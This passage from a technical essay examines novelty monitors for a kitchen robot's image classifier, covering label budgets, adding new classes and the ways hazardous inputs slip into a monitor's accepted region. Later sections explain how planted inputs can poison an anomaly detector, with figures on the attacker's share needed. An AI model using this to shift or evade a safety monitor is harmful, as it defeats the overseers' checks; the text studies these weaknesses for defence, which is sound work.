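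Another way to save effort is to ask about many inputs at once. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) proves that if the true region is a box in d dimensions, on the order of d log n questions about whole regions are enough to label n inputs correctly. For 40 neurons and 6,000 inputs, d log₂ n is about 500, ignoring an unstated constant factor. An everyday example is showing someone 30 pictures on a screen and asking "are these all mugs?", which they can answer at a glance if the answer is yes.

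When the questions wait in a queue, it also helps to choose a varied batch. A simple method starts with any picture and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those chosen so far. Suppose that after k choices, the picture farthest from the batch is at distance r from its nearest chosen picture. That picture and the k chosen ones are all at least r apart. In any other batch of k, two of these k + 1 pictures must share the same nearest chosen picture, and at least one of the two must be r/2 or more away from it. So no batch of k can bring every picture in the queue closer than r/2 to a chosen one. The method avoids asking the family ten questions about one air fryer, but it favours unusual pictures, and Sasli and Coughlin found that labelling the most unusual members of a class first slowed down learning it. The batch also isn't a random sample, so it should not be used in any estimate of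 precision.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard than keeping the estimated miss rate below a target. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know" and receive the label. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The theory limits how many times the learner can output "I don't know". If there are H candidate rules, one of them is correct and the labels are free of error, the limit is H − 1. This is because the learner answers only when all the remaining candidates agree, so each label it receives eliminates at least one of them.

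No such limit exists for boxes over real numbers. An adversary can show a mug just outside the box, wait for the box to stretch, then show another just outside the new box, and so on. Rounding each neuron's output to 256 levels restores a limit, because each false alarm must then move some bound by at least one level. For 40 neurons, the limit is 40 × 255, or 10,200 false alarms. The earlier forecast of 55 expected false alarms from 6,000 mugs is far lower largely because it assumes the mugs are exchangeable.

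*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers errors that cannot be undone. In each round, an action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances while asking a mentor a limited number of questions. Even 100 actions that are each 99% safe have only a 37% chance of all going well. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking in proportion to the length of its run or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also gives an algorithm that avoids both outcomes if experience carries over between similar inputs and the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. Under those conditions, the fraction of rounds in which the algorithm asks and its shortfall against the mentor both approach zero as the run gets longer.

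Boxes don't meet that last condition when an adversary chooses the stream. Johny points out that even intervals, which are one-dimensional boxes, have an unbounded Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best online learner. So a guarantee for a box monitor has to assume something about the stream, or the operator has to keep asking for a label before every irreversible act.

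### A query plan for one kitchen

Suppose the robot handles 500 objects a day from ten equally common classes. The builder drew each class's box over 40 neurons from 6,000 pictures that the network had not trained on. Each day, about five objects are novel, the network misclassifies another five, and the family will answer 25 questions. These figures are invented, but an operator could measure all of them in the first few weeks, when it is worth labelling every object for a day or two.

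The box bound allows false alarms on 1.3% of the 490 correct predictions, or six to seven a day. If the monitor also caught all ten wrong predictions, there would be about 17 warnings, leaving eight questions.

Suppose also that 40 accepted objects a day go into the dishwasher, which can ruin some things for good. Even if six audits a day for three months, 540 in all, found no mistakes, the dishwasher could still be ruining one object every four or five days. A better use of one question is to send a photograph of the loaded rack before the machine starts and ask whether everything in it belongs there. This checks all 40 objects before any damage is done.

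| Questions a day | What the family sees | What happens until they answer |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | warnings, with near-identical views grouped together | the robot leaves the object alone |
| 1 | a photograph of the loaded dishwasher | the machine stays off |
| 7 | other accepted objects, drawn at random (p is about 1.6%) | the robot carries on |

Three months of this yield 630 audits. If none finds a miss, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of the audited kind of acceptance was wrong, or about two objects a day. Since the monitor gives eight justified warnings a day, it could still be missing about a fifth of the errors. Showing that it misses under 5% would take about 15 months of audits without a single miss. The proven rule of Vishwakarma and colleagues needs 19,100 novel objects, which would take more than ten years at five a day, and the family would have to label all 500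 objects every day until then.

A planted test is much quicker for novel objects. The family borrows 59 things that aren't on anyone's list and shows each to the robot once. If the robot flags them all, the miss rate for things of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it accepts one, they need to show it 93 in total, with no other misses, to reach the same conclusion. Borrowed objects may not resemble what the household will buy, so the family also continues the random audits.

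The plan should change as answers come in. If the monitor learns from each confirmed false alarm, the bound on false alarms falls below four a day after three months, and the program can use the spare questions for audits. If new crockery causes 60 warnings in a day, the program draws a random sample of the groups and stores the sampling probability with each question. Two misses in any 30 audits should count as an alarm about the monitor, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if 0.5% of acceptances were wrong. The robot then stops acting on its own for the affected class, and the family labels everything the network assigns to that class until the operator has set a new threshold.

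## Adding a new class

Even after a family has labelled a few hundred pictures of air fryers, the robot has no air-fryer class. Its network has no output for air fryers, and its monitor has no clusters or distance threshold for them. To create the class, the operator has to gather the flagged pictures, work out how many kinds of object they show, name them, wait until there are enough pictures, extend the network, rebuild the clusters and set a first threshold.

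This sequence is older than activation monitors. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) described a recogniser that rejects unfamiliar inputs, gets labels for them from people and then adds the new classes. Lukina and colleagues note that it used a nearest-class-mean classifier. This kind of classifier stores the average feature vector of each class and picks the class with the closest average, so adding air fryers means storing one more average.

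The extreme value machine, which Rudd and colleagues published in 2018, stores individual examples instead. It accepts a region around each example and sets the size of that region by the distance to the nearest examples of other classes. Adding a labelled air fryer close to some mugs therefore shrinks the accepted region around those mugs, which doesn't happen with boxes.

Both methods use fixed features. When a deep network learns a new class, its features usually change too, which can make it less accurate on the classes it learned earlier.

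### Sorting warnings into groups

A single flagged picture could be a new kind of object or just an odd mug, so a program can hold flagged pictures in a buffer until a pattern appears. Masud and colleagues (2011) did this for data streams in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*. For each buffered input, their program computes a, the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the buffer, and b, the average distance to the nearest members of the closest known class. The score is

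(b − a) / max(a, b)

A picture of an air fryer with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20 scores 0.75, because it is closer to other flagged pictures than to any known class. A picture of an odd mug with a = 0.22 and b = 0.09 scores −0.59. The program declares a new class once enough buffered inputs have positive scores.

A positive score doesn't show whether the buffer holds one new class or several. If the family bought a rice cooker in the same week, both appliances may score well. *Generate, Refine, and Encode* (2025) describes a simple baseline, sequential leader clustering, that separates them with a distance limit. The first picture becomes the leader of a group. Each later picture joins a group if its distance from that group's leader is within the limit, and otherwise starts a new group.

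The grouping can depend on the order in which the pictures arrive. Suppose three pictures lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line and the limit is 1. If the picture at 0 comes first, the one at 0.8 joins it and the one at 1.6 starts a second group. If the picture at 0.8 comes first, all three form one group.

The similarity threshold is also hard to choose. *TALON* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a single threshold to group a stream of pictures. On photographs of 200 bird species, it found 153 classes, so at least 47 species had no group of their own. On 196 car models, it found 299 classes, at least 103 too many. The same threshold was too loose for the birds and too strict for the cars. SMILE, an older method they tested, split the 196 car models into as many as 4,788 groups.

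The number of groups can be nearly correct even when the groups are bad, because splitting some classes and merging others can cancel out in the count. *PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 194 groups for the 200 bird species, but put only 49.7% of the pictures in the right group, even with groups matched to species in the way that gives the highest score.

With an oracle, merging two classes does much more harm than splitting one. If the program splits the air fryers into two groups, the family gives both the same name and the program joins them. But if it merges air fryers with rice cookers, one answer mislabels every picture of whichever appliance is less common in the group. The limit should therefore be strict enough to produce too many groups rather than too few. To check whether a group mixes two classes, the program can show the family the two pictures in it that lie farthest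 apart and ask whether they show the same kind of object.

People can also split a class by giving it different names, such as "air fryer" and "fryer", so the program should offer existing names before it accepts a new one. How specific the classes should be depends on what the robot will do with the objects. The air fryer and the rice cooker can share a class if the robot only has to leave them on the counter, but not if it has to fetch one of them.

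### One answer for a whole group

Suppose the buffer holds 400 flagged pictures: 240 of air fryers, 120 of rice cookers and 40 of odd mugs. Labelling them one at a time would take the family 400 answers. A clustering program sorts them into ten groups of 40. Eight groups contain only one kind of object, one has 34 air fryers and 6 mugs, and one has 34 mugs and 6 air fryers. If the family names each group after its most common object, it gives ten answers, and 12 of the 400 pictures get the wrong label.

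Checking a few random pictures from each group is a compromise. If the family labels five of the 40 pictures in a mixed group, the chance that none is from the minority is 42%. With ten pictures, the chance is 15%. The table is based on the assumption that the family labels the rest of a group whenever the sample is mixed.

| What the family does | Average number of answers | Average number of wrong labels |
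|---|---|---|
| labels every picture | 400 | 0 |
| names each group | 10 | 12 |
| labels 5 random pictures per group | 90 | 5 |
| labels 10 random pictures per group | 151 | 2 |
| names each group and taps the pictures that don't belong | 10 names and 12 taps | 0 |

The last option is the best, as long as the family can see all 40 pictures on one screen and looks at each one carefully. Someone who is bored will tap nothing, which leaves the 12 wrong labels in place.

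So far the family's own answers have been right. If 2% of them are wrong, they add about eight wrong labels on average, whether the family labels pictures singly or names groups. The mistakes are scattered when pictures are labeled singly, but naming groups carries an 18% chance of at least one mistake, each of which mislabels most of a group of 40. The log should therefore record which labels came from the same answer, so that one correction can reverse them all.

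The 12 wrong labels from the impure groups do disproportionate damage because they can raise a class's threshold. For example, the family unknowingly labelled six air fryers "mug". If the network also called them mugs, the program counts the warnings as false alarms. In the earlier example, the air fryer was at distance 6 and the mug class had 6,000 examples, so each false alarm moved the threshold a twentieth of the way towards the input. If precision stays below its target throughout, six false alarms raise the mug threshold from 1 to about 2.3. The monitor will then accept any input within that distance that the network calls a mug.

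The six mugs labelled "air fryer" distort the new class instead. Suppose the real air fryers in one cluster span 0.42 to 0.48 on the first neuron and 0.27 to 0.33 on the second. Adding one mislabelled mug at (0.60, 0.50) makes the box 11.5 times as large, and it now covers 38% of the mug box. The monitor checks only the box for the predicted class, so this overlap would matter less if the network still recognised those mugs. But the network trains on the same wrong labels, which makes it more likely to classify a mug as an air fryer in the region where the monitor will accept that prediction.

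A clustering program can reduce this risk by leaving doubtful pictures out. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Xiong, Lai and Wang, 2026) gives them a temporary category. The program looks for pictures whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities, such as 0.46 for mug and 0.42 for air fryer, and for pictures on which two versions of the network give different results. Training then moves such a picture away from clearly wrong classes, such as book and shoe, without moving it towards mug or air fryer. Xiong and colleagues do this because their program cannot revisit old pictures, so early wrong assignments would remain as label noise. A program with an oracle can instead keep doubtful pictures in the buffer and send them to the oracle one at a time.

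### Extending the network without losing the old classes

The active-monitoring loop waits to add a new class until it has a fixed number of labelled examples, 300 in the MNIST experiment. Lukina and colleagues mention that their distance could in principle serve as a classifier if it were compared across all classes. Before then, with even 20 labelled air fryers, the robot's program could build a provisional cluster and tell the family "probably another air fryer" when it asks for a label. It should not act on that guess, because the network has not learned features that separate air fryers from everything else.

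Once there are enough examples of the new class, Lukina and colleagues remove the network's output layer, along with any layers after the last fully connected one, and attach a new output layer with one output per class. They then train the network on the stored data. The new layer has to learn the old classes again as well as the new one, so it needs the old pictures too. If the network trained on air fryers alone, it could reach perfect accuracy on that data by calling everything an air fryer.

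Losing old classes in this way is called *catastrophic forgetting*. To limit it, Lukina and colleagues keep a sample of the original training data and retrain only when needed.

If the builder keeps all the old data, the network may instead fail to learn the new class. With five old classes of 6,000 pictures each and 300 pictures of air fryers, only 1% of the training pictures show the new class. A network that never outputs "air fryer" can still be right on 99% of them. To balance the training, the builder can draw 300 pictures from each class, which uses fewer pictures of the old classes, or count each air fryer picture 20 times.

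The builder also has to choose how much of the network to retrain. If the builder freezes everything up to the feature layer, the old activation vectors stay the same and the old clusters remain valid. But the air fryer vectors also stay the same, so any that fall among the mugs remain there. Retraining the earlier layers can separate the two classes, but it changes every class's vectors.

*GOAL* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old outputs and adds new ones beside them. Each output's weights act as a direction in feature space, and the network picks the class whose direction best fits the input. To find starting directions for the new classes, it clusters the unlabelled pictures and keeps the cluster centres that least resemble any existing class. Each new output therefore starts near real examples of something new instead of at a random point.

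Han and colleagues also fix a target direction for every class in advance, with equal angles between all of them. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two targets is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and just over 90 degrees for 100. Training pulls each class towards its own target, and the unused targets are reserved for later classes. Because the old targets never move, the old classes should be less likely to drift. However, the builder has to choose K before knowing which classes will appear, and Han and colleagues leave an expandable set of targets for future work.

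To check whether the extension has gone wrong, the operator needs to measure accuracy for each class before and after it, using examples of old and new classes that were kept out of training. If accuracy on mugs has dropped from 97% to 85% and the misclassified mugs are now labelled as air fryers, the network is forgetting mugs or has learned from mislabelled ones. If air fryers are labelled as mugs, the new class has too few examples or is too similar to mugs. The air fryer examples in the test set should come from different days than those in the training set.

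### New clusters and a first threshold

After retraining, the builder runs the stored pictures through the new network and clusters each class again. Lukina and colleagues give a new class the usual starting threshold of 1, even though it has far fewer examples. With a tight box over 40 neurons, the earlier bound on the false-alarm rate, 2d/(n + 1), is 1.3% for 6,000 mugs and 27% for 300 air fryers. So the family should expect more label requests for air fryers even after the network has been retrained to recognize them.

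Even 27% is optimistic, because the network trained on those 300 pictures. Holding back half of the air fryer pictures for the monitor would fix that, but with only 150 vectors the bound rises to 53%. The bound falls as labels come in. If the box stretches after each confirmed false alarm, the bound is about 55 false alarms over the next 300 air fryer pictures and about 55 more over the 600 after that.

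The examples are also a biased sample. Nearly all of them are air fryers that the monitor flagged, so the new clusters leave out the air fryers that it accepted as mugs. If the retrained network classifies some of those as air fryers, the monitor will probably flag them as unusual, and the family can then label them.

A builder can set the first threshold more carefully by testing candidate values on known classes. For their grouping rule, Tang and colleagues replay labelled pictures of known classes in random order, as though every class were new. The first picture of each class should start a group, and every later one should join that group. Their program then chooses the threshold with the best *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on pictures that should start a group and pictures that should join one.

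To choose a distance threshold for an activation monitor, the builder could build clusters from 300 books alone, then measure how far other books and non-books are from those clusters. Suppose a threshold of 1 accepts 75% of the other books and rejects 99% of the non-books, 1.3 accepts 90% and rejects 97%, and 1.6 accepts 96% and rejects 80%. The balanced accuracies are 87%, 93.5% and 88%, so 1.3 is the best of the three. Repeating this with mugs and shoes would show how much the best threshold varies between classes.

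The rehearsal has two weaknesses. The network has already trained on thousands of books, so their vectors probably cluster more tightly than those of a class it has only just learned. Balanced accuracy weights false alarms and misses equally, whereas an operator who worries about objects in the dishwasher should choose a tighter threshold. In use, if a long run of warnings turn out to be air fryers, the threshold is too tight, and a rice cooker among the audited "air fryers" suggests it is too loose.

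### Why learning in sequence needs novelty detection

*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim et al., 2022) shows that forgetting is partly a problem of detection. It considers a classifier that learns batches of classes one after another and must then choose among all of them. For example, the robot may have learned mugs, books and shoes first, then air fryers and rice cookers.

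The argument starts from the chain rule of probability. For a picture of a mug,

P(mug) = P(first batch) × P(mug, given the first batch)

The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. That probability is the probability of the correct batch times the probability of the correct class within that batch, so the total loss is the sum of the losses for these two choices. Neither loss can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. A classifier that assigns mugs a probability of at least 0.9 must therefore assign at least 0.9 to the first batch, which contains them.

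Deciding whether a picture belongs to the first batch is novelty detection, with the second batch as the novel inputs. A classifier that does well on all the classes therefore implicitly contains a good detector for each batch. Conversely, given a good detector for each batch and a good classifier within each, one can build a good classifier for all the classes by rescaling the detectors' outputs to add up to one and multiplying each by the outputs of its batch's classifier. Kim and colleagues prove bounds on the loss for both directions.

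Because the two probabilities are multiplied, raising the lower one can help more. If the robot picks the right batch with probability 0.6 and the right class within that batch with probability 0.95, it picks the right class overall with probability 0.57. Raising the within-batch probability to 0.99 increases this to 0.59, while raising the batch probability to 0.9 increases it to 0.86.

The theorem covers detection only of classes that the system eventually learns, so it gives no assurance about a class that is in neither batch, such as waffle irons. It also doesn't require the detector to be an activation monitor, but it does give a reason to expect that a feature layer in which air fryers and mugs overlap will cause trouble for both the monitor and the extended network.

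### Discovering classes without an oracle

Of the experiments in this section, only those by Lukina and colleagues add classes to an activation monitor. They report how many classes the system learned and the adapted network's overall accuracy, but not its accuracy on old and new classes separately. The best evidence on that comes from related classifiers in a field called *generalized category discovery*. A program gets labelled pictures of some classes, then an unlabelled mixture of those classes and new ones. It has to recognise the pictures from the known classes and group the rest. Since the groups have no names, the scorer then matches them to the true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

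In the continual version, the mixtures arrive in stages and the program can't keep earlier pictures. Han and colleagues assume that the number of new classes at each stage is given or estimated. In the on-the-fly version, pictures arrive one at a time and the program must answer immediately. Both Tang and colleagues and Wu, Yan and colleagues have the program determine the number of classes, but the scorer keeps only as many of the largest groups as there are true classes.

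| Study | Oracle | Number of new classes | Test | Accuracy on the originally labelled classes | Accuracy on the discovered classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | none | given or estimated | CIFAR-100, five stages | 91.0% before, 79.2% at the end | 65.1% after one stage, 43.8% at the end |
| Xiong and colleagues | none | set for each stage | Tiny-ImageNet, five stages | 85.2% before, 76.0% at the end | 58.5% after one stage, 30.5% at the end |
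| Wu, Yan and colleagues | none | found by the program | 200 bird species, one pass | 63.5% | 33.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | none | found by the program | 200 bird species, one pass | 67.1% | 41.0% |

Accuracy stays fairly high on the originally labelled classes but is much lower on the discovered ones. In the first two rows, the number of discovered classes also grows over the five stages, from 10 to 50 on CIFAR-100, so accuracy falls because the task gets harder as well as because of forgetting.

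Han and colleagues' main result is a reduction in forgetting, which they measure as the largest drop in accuracy on old classes. They report an average drop of 10.3 percentage points over four datasets, compared with 26.4 for Happy (2024), the strongest earlier method. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 11.8 and 29.4, but those two figures measure different things.

The scores show what each paper means by "old" and "new" classes, because overall accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies on the two groups. In the last stage, Happy scored 60.0% overall, 61.0% on old classes and 51.3% on new ones, which fit only if "old" means the 90 classes from all earlier stages and "new" means the latest ten. The corresponding scores of Han and colleagues are 61.5%, 79.2% and 43.8%, which fit only if "old" means the 50 classes that had labels at the start and "new" means all 50 found since. Their old-class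 score therefore covers only classes learned with labels, while Happy's also covers 40 that it had to discover.

The overall score of Han and colleagues' method puts bounds on its forgetting by Happy's definition. If the method scored 61.5% on all 100 classes, its accuracy on the first 90 was between 57.2% and 68.3%, depending on how it did on the last ten. Its forgetting was then between 23 and 34 points, compared with 29.4 for Happy, so it may have forgotten slightly less or slightly more. Its overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on how forgetting is defined, is higher than Happy's by 1.5 points in the last stage and by 3.1 on average.

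The same ambiguity appears within a single row of Xiong and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results. "Old" seems to mean the original 50 classes in stages two to four, but 90 classes in stage five. At least part of the drop in old accuracy between the last two stages, from 81.9% to 62.7%, comes from this change rather than from sudden forgetting. On Tiny-ImageNet, where they score their own method and Happy in the same way, their method gains 3.1 points over Happy on discovered classes and loses 0.6 on the original ones.

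Tests that remove one part of a method at a time avoid some of these problems. Adding the fixed target directions raised the accuracy of Han and colleagues' method from 78.4% to 83.2% on old classes and from 52.4% to 58.4% on new ones, averaged over four datasets. This is better evidence for the fixed directions than the comparison with Happy. The temporary category for doubtful pictures had less effect by itself, raising the overall accuracy of Xiong and colleagues' method by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and lowering it by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

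Learning from unlabelled pictures during use does not always help either. Wu, Yan and colleagues update both the stored class averages and the network as pictures arrive. With a stronger pretrained network than the one in the table, this raised overall accuracy on the car models from 49.0% to 53.5%. On the birds, accuracy was 45.7% without any updates, 46.7% with updates to the averages alone, and 45.5% with updates to both, so updating the network from its own guesses slightly lowered accuracy. An operator with an oracle has good reason to wait for real labels before retraining.

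Active versions of category discovery use a few labels from an oracle. One of them, SynC, which Tang and colleagues include in their comparison, combines light active learning with features that draw on language. It reached 54.3% on the labelled bird species and 40.9% on the new ones, and produced 444 groups for 200 species. That is no better than Tang and colleagues' own result without an oracle, but the two methods use different features and grouping rules, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the labels helped. A fair test would run the same method with and without the labels.

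### Objects that the detector never reports

In open-world object detection, an oracle again supplies the labels, but the model must also find the objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph et al., 2021) defined the task. A detector draws a rectangle around each object in a scene, marks unfamiliar ones as "unknown", and later learns the classes that people have labelled. The labels also determine the number of new classes. As in category discovery, researchers score the earlier and newly learned classes separately, because a detector can also forget earlier classes when it learns new ones.

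The extra difficulty comes from the training pictures. A photograph of a kitchen may have rectangles around the mugs but none around the air fryer, and ordinary training treats everything without a rectangle as background. The detector therefore learns to ignore air fryers before anyone adds them as a class. If a robot's activation monitor checks only the objects that a detector reports, an ignored air fryer produces no activation vector to check, so it doesn't trigger a warning, enter a buffer or count towards the 300 examples, however often the robot drives past it.

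## Keeping hazardous inputs out of the known region

A *hazard* here is an input that leads to damage if the robot acts on the network's prediction. For example, if the network classifies an air fryer as a mug, the robot may put the air fryer in the dishwasher. A hazard can set off a warning at first, but the family's answer to the warning may enlarge the known region to include it. The monitor then stops warning about that hazard.

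### When every label is correct

Hazardous inputs can enter the known region even if nobody makes a mistake, because when the monitor expands a box to include an input confirmed as a mug, it also takes in untested space around that input. Henzinger and colleagues note that further training can only raise the acceptance rate. To catch novel inputs that land inside a box, they suggest running a different kind of novelty detector in parallel, which would add its own false alarms.

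A correct class label also doesn't establish that the robot can act safely. In the scheme of Lukina and colleagues, the oracle only names the class. Suppose the robot is clearing the table and the monitor flags a mug of boiling tea because of the steam. The family correctly answers "mug". The program counts the flag as a false alarm and loosens the mug region, so the robot later picks up a steaming mug without an alarm and spills it.

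The program could instead ask both "What is this?" and "May the robot pick up things like this?" It would enlarge the region only if the first answer matches the prediction and the second is yes. The picture of the tea could still help train the network to recognise mugs. The second question takes a few seconds, and it helps only if full and empty mugs produce different vectors at the feature layer. A network trained only to name mugs may not register the tea, and the monitor would then accept the full mug without asking anything. In that case, the robot would need another sensor, such as a thermometer.

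### One wrong label in a thousand

Oracles also make mistakes. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 inputs, 50 of which are hazards, and the oracle wrongly confirms the network's predicted class for 2% of the hazards. The oracle then misses one hazard on average. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one and a 26% chance that it misses two or more.

An oracle that makes only this one mistake is right 99.9% of the time, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how it handles hazards. An operator can measure the 2% directly by slipping pictures of known hazards into the questions. The rate is unlikely to stay constant. If a tired person answers half of the questions and passes 10% of hazards, the average number of absorbed hazards rises from one to three. A tightly cropped photograph can also raise the rate, even for an alert person, because the crop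 may leave out the cable that shows the object is electrical.

How much the known region grows when it absorbs one hazardous input depends on how the monitor updates. In the two-neuron example, if the oracle mislabels the air fryer at (0.45, 0.30) as a mug, a monitor that stretches its box widens the second neuron's range from 0.45–0.51 to 0.30–0.51, which makes the box 3.5 times as large.

A monitor using Lukina and colleagues' threshold rule instead raises the mug threshold if its precision is below target. The threshold rises from 1 to 1.25 with 6,000 recorded mugs, and from 1 to 6 with only 300. The table shows the result of each update for three objects that the network classifies as mugs, assuming the cluster centre and radii don't change.

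| Object | Stretched box | Threshold of 1.25 (6,000 mugs) | Threshold of 6 (300 mugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same air fryer, at (0.45, 0.30) | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Another view of it, at (0.47, 0.32) | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| A glass jar at (0.40, 0.515) | rejected | accepted | accepted |

The stretched box lets in the air fryer and everything between it and the mugs. The threshold of 1.25 still keeps the air fryer out, but it lets in the jar, which lies on the opposite side of the mugs and is unrelated to the mistake. The threshold also widens every other mug cluster by a quarter in each direction. Checking whether the monitor still rejects the air fryer would therefore miss both of these effects.

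The right-hand column shows why young classes need the most careful labelling. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) describe a factory inspection system in which a worker's answer directly edits a stored bank of image features. They likewise expect mislabelling to do the most harm when the bank is small, although they simulated the worker's answers from the true labels and leave trials with real people for later.

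A hazard absorbed into the known region can stay there for a long time. If the robot sees the air fryer once a day and the program audits 1.6% of accepted inputs, the program will take about two months on average to first audit an input showing the air fryer.

### Drift in small steps

Suppose grease slowly clouds the robot's camera, so that every mug's value on the second neuron falls by 0.005 a week. Each week a mug lands just below the box, the family confirms it, and the lower bound drops slightly. After 30 weeks the bound has fallen from 0.45 to 0.30. When somebody cleans the lens, the mugs return to their old values and the air fryer returns to (0.45, 0.30). The box now accepts the air fryer, even though every label was right and no single step was larger than a twelfth of the box's original height.

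A check that compares each update only with the previous version will pass all 30 steps, so the operator also needs to compare the region with the original one. Another remedy is to discard old data, so that the box covers only the mugs of the last few weeks and moves with them instead of growing. But this also makes it easier for someone to shift the box on purpose.

### How far planted inputs can move a centre

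*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker could shift a simple detector by feeding it inputs. The detector stores the average of past inputs, called the centroid, and accepts anything within a fixed radius of it. It then adds every accepted input to the average without anyone checking it. The attacker can add inputs but can't alter or delete existing ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state, since a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

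They measure the shift in radii. If the detector started with n inputs and remembers everything, i planted inputs can move the centre by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

Each new input counts for less as the memory grows, so the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead keeps its memory at n inputs by removing one "average" input for each new one, the worst-case shift is i/n, which grows in a straight line. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs this many inputs:

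| Shift of the centre | Detector remembers everything | Detector remembers 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |

If the detector removes a random input, the shift grows in the same straight line on average, and removing the oldest is essentially no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored input nearest to the new one, which preserves variety. In simulations the shift still grew in a straight line, and with many dimensions it grew faster than when the detector removed the average. On recorded web traffic it grew about half as fast, and the attacks succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the detector's 250 starting inputs.

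All of these figures apply when the attacker supplies the whole stream. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of it and the detector accepts all the harmless inputs, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. A planted input can push the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. Once the centre has moved by D radii, a harmless input pulls it back by D/n on average, because harmless inputs are still centred on the old position. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. With a 5% share, the centre moves by at most 0.053 radii on average. With 50%, it can move by a full radius.

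For 20 kinds of attack on web servers, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to succeed (their text gives a wider range, 5 to 20%). They simulated one case where the formula predicted 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

In practice, a shifted detector also starts to reject some harmless inputs, which then stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the limit, the operator reloads a safe earlier state and pauses the updates. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the inputs, the bound on the expected shift rises slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

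### What carries over to an active monitor

Lukina and colleagues' monitor also moves its cluster centres towards new data, so the results on memory are relevant to it. A program that keeps every labelled mug resembles the detector that keeps all its past data. A program that saves space by keeping a fixed number of mugs and discarding others at random gives new mugs more influence.

Active monitoring differs from the detector of Kloft and Laskov mainly in having an oracle, a person who labels inputs. Their detector adds inputs to its average when it accepts them, whereas active monitoring adds inputs that the monitor rejected and the oracle then labelled. A planted air fryer gets into the mug cluster only if the oracle labels it a mug. This makes an attack harder, but a planted object that really is an unusual mug gets a correct label and still enlarges the known region.

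In other respects the active monitor is more exposed. A flagged input can lie at any distance from the centre, so it can move the centre further than an accepted input, which must lie within one radius. The thousands of ordinary mugs that the monitor accepts never enter the labelled data, so they don't pull the centre back. The attacker's influence therefore depends on their share of the *labels*. Five planted objects among 500 are 1% of what the robot sees, but they are a third of the labels if the monitor flags 15 objects that day.

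The threshold is also a bigger weakness than the centre. If a mislabelled air fryer 6 radii from the centre is added to a cluster of 6,000 mugs, the centre moves by about 0.001 radii, while the threshold rises by 0.25 radii, about 250 times as much. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed, so their bounds don't cover changes in the threshold.

For the same reason, the limit on false alarms doesn't carry over to a region that grows. When a region of fixed size moves towards a hazard, it stops covering some genuine mugs, and the resulting false alarms reveal the attack. A growing region still covers those mugs, so false alarms become rarer as it approaches the hazard. An operator who watched only the false alarm rate would think the monitor was improving.

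### Learning without an oracle

*Test-time adaptation* does not use an oracle. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes the standard form of this approach as making small updates to a model during use, without true labels. Most methods learn only from inputs on which the model is confident, because uncertain predictions make the updates unstable. This restriction is weak protection against novel objects, since a classifier can mislabel an air fryer as a mug with high confidence.

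Some of these methods have large reported gains in spotting unknown inputs. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores the hidden-layer features of the inputs that look least familiar, then treats later inputs as more suspicious if they resemble the stored ones, without changing the network. On CIFAR-100, with a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, the method accepted 24.7% of clearly different unknown inputs, compared with 50.7% for the best rival. When the unknown inputs resembled the known ones, it accepted 57.0%, slightly more than the best rival's 55.1%. This pattern makes sense because the method learns from its own guesses, which are probably least reliable on the unknown inputs that are hardest to recognise.

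*TINS* (2026) reports accepting only 6.8% of unknown inputs when the known data is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The result was nearly the same across three random orderings of the stream. But random orderings are a mild test, because unknown inputs often arrive in bursts in real use.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a single-author preprint, shows that a store meant for unknown inputs can fill with known ones when unknown inputs are rare and come in bursts. If a batch contains only known inputs, a method that must store something stores the oddest of them. Similar known inputs then look unknown too, so the method stores more of those. Known inputs ended up making up over 90% of the store, and the chance of ranking an unknown input above a known one was 0.163 lower on average than with the same detector left unchanged.

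The preprint models how errors build up in the store. If a share ρ of the store is wrong, the chance that the next addition is wrong is a + bρ, and the share settles at a/(1 − b) when b is below 1. The measured value of b was about 0.95. At b = 0.95, if 4.5% of additions are wrong when the store has no errors, the store eventually becomes 90% wrong.

These errors make the detector more likely to treat known inputs as unknown. Hazardous inputs enter the known region through the opposite error, when the detector stores unknown inputs as known. In the same experiments, that error reduced performance much less, by 0.026 on average.

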